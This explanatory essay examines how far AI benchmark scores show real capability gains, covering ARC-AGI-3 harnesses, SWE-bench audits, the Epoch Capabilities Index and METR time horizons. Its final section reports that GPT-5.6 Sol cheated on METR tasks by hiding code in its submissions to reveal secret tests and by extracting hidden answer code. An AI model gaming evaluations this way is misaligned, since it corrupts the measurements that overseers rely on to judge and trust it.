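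It is less clear whether Astra acquires skills efficiently in Chollet's sense. Action counts leave out any practice a model had before the test, and a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. Astra also looks less efficient when measured by cost. The standard-harness run cost $26,000, and ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would pay for roughly 2,000 human attempts.

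ARC Prize denies that Astra is AGI, for reasons that are more about the test than the model. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is rarely true of real work. ARC Prize now wants to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves, neither of which these games involve.

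### How much the harness contributed

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes between moves. It scored 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the earlier part of a long session to fit the model's limited working memory. Losing that reasoning after each move probably makes the model play worse, as it would a chess player who had only her notes.

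The dispute began when OpenAI complained, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness made Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, look far weaker than it was. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, while Sol completed all six with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the main disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features Claude's already had. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and treats them as measuring different things.

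For a customer who wants to know what Astra can do, the relevant harness is the one it will run in. Judging whether Astra is a leap over Sol requires the same harness for both, which many people overlooked. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the popular comparison added 37 points to Astra's lead. The lead is real either way, since even a tripled score would leave Sol far below 99.9%.

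Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% at the low setting, so a little reasoning apparently made it much worse. ARC Prize doesn't explain this drop, and it is a good reason not to read much into any one configuration.

Later models have scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% on 13 October, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% in early November, and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. The list gives one figure per model without naming the harness, and its figure for Astra is the one from the Provider Adapter, so none of these scores should be compared with 62.7%. Still, a second developer had a model near the top within six weeks of Astra's release, so if Astra was a step change,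 competitors were about to make it too.

### The two SWE-bench audits

Faulty questions were a bigger problem in software engineering, where the best-known benchmark was SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests, most of which the project's programmers wrote.

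In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the small gain to faults in the benchmark rather than a slowdown in AI progress. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned. Others checked for things the problem hadn't asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the problem described only one.

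That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would have scored about 84%. Progress had slowed because models were approaching that limit, which the faulty tests had created.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the problem didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the option from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID number. This proves that the models were trained on some of the benchmark's problems or solutions, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many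 points this added to their scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

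Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were so strict that they rejected correct solutions, while others were lax enough to pass incomplete ones. The engineers thought laxness was the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70% from the sound ones, so at least ten points of the record score came from broken tasks. But models also improved on the sound tasks. Even if the latest model passed every broken task and the earliest passed none, the sound tasks would have contributed about 50 points to the later score and 23 to the earlier one. Bad marking can't account for that difference, but training exposure might account for some of it.

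### Problems further from the training data

One way to deal with exposure is to give models problems they are unlikely to have practised. The cleanest attempt is Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), which describes 100 positions from a secret variant of a well-known game. The model has to find the single best move in each. A program played random games up to the middle and kept positions with one clearly best move, much as Epoch AI did for its *Chess Puzzles*. Epoch AI takes the rise in scores on these puzzles as evidence against the strongest version of the view that AI systems fail at anything far from their training.

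Epoch AI publishes no example positions or transcripts, so outsiders can't judge how unfamiliar the puzzles are. A variant of a well-known game may share most of its tactics with the original. With only 100 positions, small gains could also be due to chance.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and try example inputs. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the model has never seen. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the job would take a human engineer between 2 and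 17 weeks without AI help.

Opus 4.7's best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if it passes every test, so this counts as a failure, though Epoch AI reasonably calls it near-perfect. Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend heavily on where the threshold is set.

Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar. This progress is fast, but much slower than on FrontierMath Tier 4 or ARC-AGI-3.

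The original programs are public, so models have probably seen their code. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they partly remembered. It also had models write their versions in several languages, and they did nearly as well in languages like Ada, which have far less public code than Go. Reciting the original wouldn't be enough to do this, because a model would at least have to translate the code it remembered.

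This shows that programming skill carries over to a less familiar notation, but not that models can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem, since the algorithms are the same in every language. MirrorCode also defines precisely what the program should do, and models can check their work at any time. Epoch AI is unsure how far this flexibility extends to tasks where success is harder to verify.

### Which claims one benchmark can carry

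Two models can get similar scores on one benchmark and very different scores on its successor. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. Part of that gap might come from the harness. The rest could arise because ARC-AGI-3's games need an ability that Inkling lacks, or only because scores on them rise sharply around a certain level of ability and Inkling is just below it. Two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

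Astra could also be called a leap, a modest upgrade or a step backwards from GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the benchmark. Its ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times Sol's. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported an increase from 65.7% to 72.6%. On GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, enough for Sol to win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra took about half as many turns per task as Sol on GDPval-AA, so it may have stopped too early.

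A single benchmark is therefore most useful for supporting claims that models have crossed a threshold, provided that the claims describe the tasks and not a broader ability. For example, MirrorCode can nearly support the claim that "models can now rebuild a 16,000-line program from its behaviour". Secret tests can also provide evidence of the weaker kind of novelty, which is success on problems unlike the training material. They provide little evidence about whether a model's ideas are new, because the answers are already known and are marked without regard to how the model found them.

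The evidence for a trend break is much weaker. The benchmarks with the sharpest rises are usually new ones where scores started near zero, so they have little history to compare with, and people notice them because scores rose. A shape change is even harder to establish from a single benchmark, since it requires knowing how the same models did on easier tasks. ARC-AGI-1 is no longer useful for that comparison because ten of the models on ARC Prize's list are tied at 98.5% on it, including some that are 65 points apart on ARC-AGI-3.

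## Combined capability indices and the speed-up of 2024

A single benchmark can rarely show a trend break, because leading models often go from the bottom of its scale to the top within a year or two. Researchers can get a longer record by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Progress on this index sped up in 2024, to nearly double its earlier rate by one estimate. How much of that change came from the models rather than the tests is disputed.

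### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index, with funding from Google DeepMind. They assume that one number can describe each model's capability, and that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%. This is the item response formula applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question.

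Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues fitted them all together, choosing the values that brought the formula's scores as close as possible to the real ones. The fit uses no release dates or computing power figures, so it does not force progress to follow a straight line over time.

Suppose two models, X and Y, both take an old benchmark and a new one.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
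|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 5% |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% |

We have only four scores and six unknowns (two capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes), but we can choose two of the unknowns freely. We set the old benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. X's score of 50% on it then means a capability of 0, and Y's 88% means a capability of 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. Y scores 50% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. X's capability is two units below that difficulty and X scores 5%, which is σ(−3), so the new benchmark's slope must be 1.5.

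A third model, Z, takes only the new benchmark and scores 82%, which is σ(1.5). With a slope of 1.5, Z must be one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, at 3. The formula also predicts that Z would score 95% on the old benchmark, which it never took. Without models like X and Y that took both tests, we couldn't tell whether 82% on the new one was better or worse than 88% on the old one.

The zero point is arbitrary because only the difference between capability and difficulty affects a score. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. The unit is arbitrary too, because multiplying the capabilities and difficulties by ten and dividing the slopes by ten doesn't change the predictions either. X, Y and Z could equally have capabilities of 100, 120 and 130. Ho and colleagues fixed their scale with WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, which gave GPT-5 a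 capability of 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it would be meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable based on those numbers.

Ho and colleagues had far less complete data than in the example. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out any model with three or fewer results. They think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most models still scored near the floor on them. The weighting also depends partly on how the benchmarks happen to be divided, because splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

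The overall rate of progress doesn't depend much on any one benchmark, though. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, and the median growth of the leading models was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included. The shape of the curve is harder to justify, because a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did. This is one reason to be careful when comparing gaps on the index, although Epoch AI says that gaps of the same size are, at least in theory, equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale.

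### The record since 2023

The table lists some of the models that had the highest ECI score when they came out. The scores up to June 2026 are from one edition of Epoch AI's data. The score for GPT-6 Astra is from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores can shift by about a point between editions, because new results change the whole fit.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
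|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 121–130 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123–129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133–138 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141–144 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145–149 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153–157 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159–165 |
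| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159–166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | |

The record score barely moved in the 13 months after GPT-4. Then the reasoning model o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by almost seven points, and o1 added another six within about three months. Since then growth has been fairly steady, and Epoch AI's line rises by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a dashboard from December 2025, starts its line at the start of 2024 and gives 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18.

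If we start from GPT-5's score and add 14 points a year, we get an index score of about 165 for September 2026. Astra, the model that ARC Prize credited with a step change, scored 166, which is almost exactly on trend.

### Detecting a change of pace

Ho and colleagues also built a detector for accelerations. It fits two straight lines to the leading models' scores, one before a breakpoint and one after, with the breakpoint placed at the date that gives the best fit. A change counts as an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. On the real scores, the best breakpoint was April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after (roughly 8 and 16 ECI points). The ratio is 1.95, so the speed-up narrowly missed the threshold.

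They tested the detector on invented data, where they knew the right answer, before running it on the real scores. When they made capability growth double at a chosen date, the detector usually found the change within two or three months if the data were not too noisy. But when growth stayed constant, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. This is not very surprising, because a method that can choose its own breakpoint will often find a date after which growth happens to look faster.

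Even if the detector caught every real doubling, someone who thought an acceleration was 50% likely should raise that to only about 72% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a similar estimate, a 90% acceleration in April 2024. This figure depends a lot on a few early scores. In the same data, Google's GLaM scored 109 in December 2021, GPT-3.5 scored 119 in March 2022, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127 in April 2024. Progress up to April 2024 was therefore about 8 points a year starting from GLaM, but only about 4 starting from GPT-3.5, three months later. The later rate was about 15 points a year, so the pace would have nearly doubled if measured from GLaM and more than tripled if measured from GPT-3.5. GLaM's 90% interval runs from 89 to 116, so the data are little help in choosing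 between the two.

### Eight curves and four measures

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, whether or not the underlying trend has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tests curves on data that wasn't used to fit them. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the results up to some date, measured its error in predicting the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated this.

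It did this for four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The third was an index that Epoch AI built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth was a similar index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

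The simplest of the eight candidate curves was a single straight line, which means no acceleration. Another had separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third allowed one bend at any date. The other five sped up continuously, ranging from a line that curves very slightly upward to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across all three. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times steeper. The result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in different ways, including one that filled in the days between releases so that a burst of new models wouldn't look like faster progress.

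On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions, so there was no sign of a speed-up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at such conditions. It also points out that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a speed-up hard to detect.

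The two separate lines had an advantage over the other curves because Epoch AI chose this split in 2026, when it was already known that reasoning models had done well. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The difference matters for forecasts because two straight lines imply steady progress from here, while a hyperbola implies explosive growth. Astra's score came five months after the test and fits a straight line, which is modest evidence against the more sharply accelerating curves.

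Epoch AI is also cautious about what caused the speed-up. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and more computing power for each answer. The label "reasoning model" covers both changes. The three measures on which progress sped up also consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers can easily train models on such tasks, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

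### Sharper benchmarks as a rival explanation

Another explanation is that the tests changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, and their slopes in the ECI are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. If models improve at a constant rate but move from tests with shallow slopes to tests with steep ones, their scores will start to climb faster.

The index is supposed to correct for this by estimating each benchmark's slope. In the earlier example, Z scored 82% on a benchmark with a slope of 1.5, which put it one unit above Y. If the fit had wrongly given that benchmark a slope of 1, Z would have been placed 1.5 units above Y, and progress would have looked 50% faster. The same error across dozens of new benchmarks would bend the whole trend upward.

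Such errors are plausible. Ho and colleagues added a penalty for large values to their fit, which tends to make steep slopes look shallower. Without such a penalty, newer benchmarks come out about twice as steep as older ones. Epoch AI's current method instead pulls slopes towards a typical value, by an amount estimated from the data. Both methods assume that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve apart from its slope and difficulty, but real benchmarks fit that curve only roughly.

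Slope errors alone probably can't explain the whole speed-up. If the fit didn't correct at all for a 1.5-fold difference in slopes, progress would appear to speed up by a factor of 1.5, less than the factor of about 1.9 that Epoch AI found. The twofold difference would be enough only if the fit corrected for almost none of it.

A second version of the argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that the steeper slopes reflect a change in what the index measures. The new benchmarks mostly test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are trained to do well. If a school replaced more of the essay questions in its general exam with algebra each year, pupils who had taken extra algebra lessons would seem to be getting better at everything. The new questions would also separate pupils more sharply, because they would test the skill on which they differ.

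This would still leave a real speed-up in mathematics and coding, so it is compatible with much of what Epoch AI says. The disagreement is mainly over whether *general* capability sped up.

WeirdML V2 fits the rival explanation quite well. It is one benchmark, so its mix of subjects can't change as new tests arrive, and its trend is straight. The original WeirdML also has a shallow slope in the ECI. Epoch AI compares it with ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, or two and a half years of progress at the current rate, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI. A single test with a shallow slope can therefore measure progress over a long period.

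The other measures may share the ECI's problem. Most of the material in the mathematics index is from 2024 or later, and its main older component, MATH Level 5, has a shallower slope than the newer ones. METR's test suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and leading models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time their progress sped up. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, the time horizon would show a bend for the same reason as the ECI. Agreement among the three measures is much weaker evidence of a speed-up if they could all be wrong in the same way.

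Non-reasoning models also improved faster on the ECI, which would not be expected if reasoning models caused the speed-up. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months before April 2024, then by 10 points in the next 11 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues' breakpoint also falls five months before the first reasoning models came out. Developers may have got better at training ordinary models too, or the new benchmarks may have widened the score gaps between all models. Some of the change may also be noise. GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide, so an error in that one score could explain most of the flat stretch before April 2024.

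Both sides can explain WeirdML V2's straight line, so it can't settle the dispute. A better test would give the same questions to models from 2022 up to the present and look for a bend in the results. The questions would have to range from very easy to very hard, since the best models now answer nearly everything on the older benchmarks. Many early models can still be downloaded, so researchers could run them on new tests. Including subjects such as writing or judging images would be especially useful, because developers have had less reason to concentrate their training there.

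An easier check would be to refit the index with old and new benchmarks matched for slope and subject. If the bend stayed the same size, the rival explanation would be much weaker. If the bend shrank in line with the difference in slopes, the 2024 speed-up would seem more likely to be a product of the tests.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as a single index requires. Ho and colleagues' formula describes each model with just one number, yet it explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

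People often compare this to intelligence tests, where someone who is good at verbal puzzles also tends to be good at spatial ones. Epoch AI considers whether AI models have a similar general factor, and suggests it might be related to how long a model can reason coherently. It also suggests that developers may instead be collecting training data for each area separately, because they want every new model to improve in many areas. Scores would then rise together even if getting better at chemistry did nothing for a model's coding.

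Some correlation would appear in any case, because the data include small models from 2023 alongside the largest models of 2026. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Comparing models of about the same date and size is more informative, and the differences there are less uniform. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests working out where a photo was taken, while Gemini models beat the prediction on GeoBench. They also cite an analysis that found a second dimension in the scores, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness".

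The ranking at the top of the index can also depend on how much weight each subject gets. Lee reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164. On an index made only of software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, and Astra's record score of 170 is for mathematics. An index that gave more weight to software could put Fable 5.1 first.

An experiment could separate the two explanations better than correlations can. A developer would take two copies of a model, give one extra training in a single subject, and test whether it also improved in unrelated subjects. Improvement of about the same size in every subject would be good evidence for a general ability. If only the trained subject improved, the correlation would mostly reflect how companies choose their training data. The rising scores on Epoch AI's secret game puzzles suggest that at least some skill carries over to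 unpractised tasks, but they don't show how much.

Even if benchmarks share a real general factor, it might not extend far beyond them, because benchmark designers prefer short tasks with clear answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

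## Task length in human working time

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. Everyone knows what an hour is, whereas a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's chart of these horizons is now one of the best known in AI, and people often cite it as proof that progress is exponential.

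### From timed programmers to a horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as a question about programming language syntax. One task that takes about eight hours involves writing custom code for graphics processors to speed up a Python tool that tests trading strategies. The longest take about 30 hours. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

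METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can, usually collecting about four attempts. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians, reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

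The AI model then gets six independent runs at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 1. It should succeed on 94% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If β were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are.

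With β at 1, the 99% horizon would be less than two and a half minutes. On the page where it publishes its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may succeed every time at some and fail every time at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time evidently leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model.

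### The record from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models, several as rounded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The dates are release dates, except for Claude Mythos Preview, whose date is when METR evaluated an early version (March 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
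| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. METR suspected a speed-up as early as 2025, but its evidence then was six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current suite in January, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

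Those 89 days are slightly too short. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until March 2026, METR's software added a penalty to the fit that the method didn't call for. Removing it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Estimates for older models changed less, so the trend became a little flatter.

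The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original task suite with the current one, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to around 3 hours. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but those margins are wide.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with results from 26 models. In one analysis, they replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. In another, they used item response theory to estimate a separate difficulty for every task and compared these estimates with human time.

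In both analyses, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. For a typical model, a 20-minute task was barely harder than a 3-minute one.

Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Suppose a 3-minute task has a difficulty of 0 logits, a 30-minute task 0.3 and a 5-hour task 2 (these numbers are invented). A model with an ability of 0 has a horizon of 3 minutes, but it succeeds on 43% of the 30-minute tasks. Another 0.3 logits of ability would raise that to 50%, and its horizon to 30 minutes. Reaching 5 hours would then take a further 1.7 logits, nearly six times as much.

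Nguyen and Fithian tested their two curves on groups of tasks held back from the fitting. On average, both curves predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three methods give nearly the same results, so refitting doesn't change the latest horizons much.

The flat stretch doesn't explain away the speed-up either. Leading models took 21 months, from GPT-4 to o1, to cross most of it. They then covered a longer and steeper stretch, from 40 minutes to 12 hours, in 14 months. If the first stretch was easier, ability has sped up by more than the chart suggests.

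In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's axis, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons and, oddly, closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's chart may really show how well models do on the whole suite, expressed in hours.

### A test score expressed in hours

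A more fundamental objection is that a steady rise in the share of METR's tasks that models complete translates into an exponential rise in their horizon. The logarithm of the horizon is almost a linear function of that share, and the horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points.

The horizon rose by 426 minutes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, from 293 to 719. Hardly anyone believes that this one update added more capability than all earlier AI research combined, but that would follow if every hour of horizon represented the same amount of capability. The share of tasks completed rose by only about eight percentage points. The horizon doubled 1.3 times, compared with about six times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Even on the 80% horizon, the update looks much smaller, at around 40% of all earlier gains.

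The exponential growth in task length could come more from the way people work than from AI. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, steady AI progress will look exponential when measured in human time. Someone fluent in French can read a page in a minute or two, while a beginner with a dictionary might need an hour, but that doesn't mean the fluent reader knows 30 times as much French. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On tasks taken from maintaining METR's own code, METR's engineers were roughly ten times as fast as the programmers it hired.

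Working time can be defended as a natural unit of labour, because employers buy work by the hour and a system that can take over jobs twice as long can do something its predecessor couldn't, whatever happened to its score. This defence supports a claim about task length, such as "models now complete 12-hour tasks at a 50% success rate", better than the claim that models are twice as useful as when they completed 6-hour tasks at that rate. A firm may gain little from a system that fails half the time if checking its work takes a day, and it may gain a lot from one that does five-minute jobs almost perfectly.

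The growth is a real finding. METR's fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the horizons to rise exponentially over time. METR also compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. The objection applies to treating equal steps in hours as equal steps in capability. Treating each doubling as an equal step avoids the absurd result about Opus 4.6, but the flat stretch shows that doublings aren't all equal either.

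### A possible cause of the bend in 2024

The switch from short tasks to longer ones might explain some of the speed-up, just as newer benchmarks might explain some of it in the Epoch Capabilities Index. About a quarter of METR's suite consists of very short tasks, most with a single step. Most of the rest come from a set called HCAST, whose tasks run from minutes to many hours. The leading models' scores began to climb faster soon after they passed 25%, which is roughly where the models had no very short tasks left to solve. Longer tasks probably separate models more sharply, because each resembles a chain of short ones, and small improvements on each step multiply.

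The results for Opus 4.6 also suggest that the two sets need different slopes. If we change its failures on short tasks to passes, its horizon falls by about a quarter, even though its record has improved. This happens because METR fits one slope for each model across all task lengths. Failures on very short tasks make the curve shallower, so without them it drops more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

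It doesn't show how much of the bend comes from the change in tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's models can't settle this, because they also assume the same slope for every task. Fitting a separate slope to each set of tasks would be a fairly easy test. If the bend remained, the evidence for a speed-up since 2024 would be much stronger.

### The top of the scale

METR's suite is running out of difficult tasks. Only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above that length. The human times for long tasks are also less reliable, because METR has measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

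A horizon has no maximum, so saturation shows up as a growing margin of error. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. His colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice the six hours estimated for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but its interval is so wide that six hours is plausible for Opus 4.6 too. Many people took the doubling as a sign that progress was speeding up again.

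Cheating makes the problem worse. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

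Sol's horizon came out at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated. The lowest and highest figures are more than four doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since o1. Counting cheating runs as failures lowers the horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also notes that its prompts may influence how often a model cheats, so the same model could get a different horizon with slightly different instructions.

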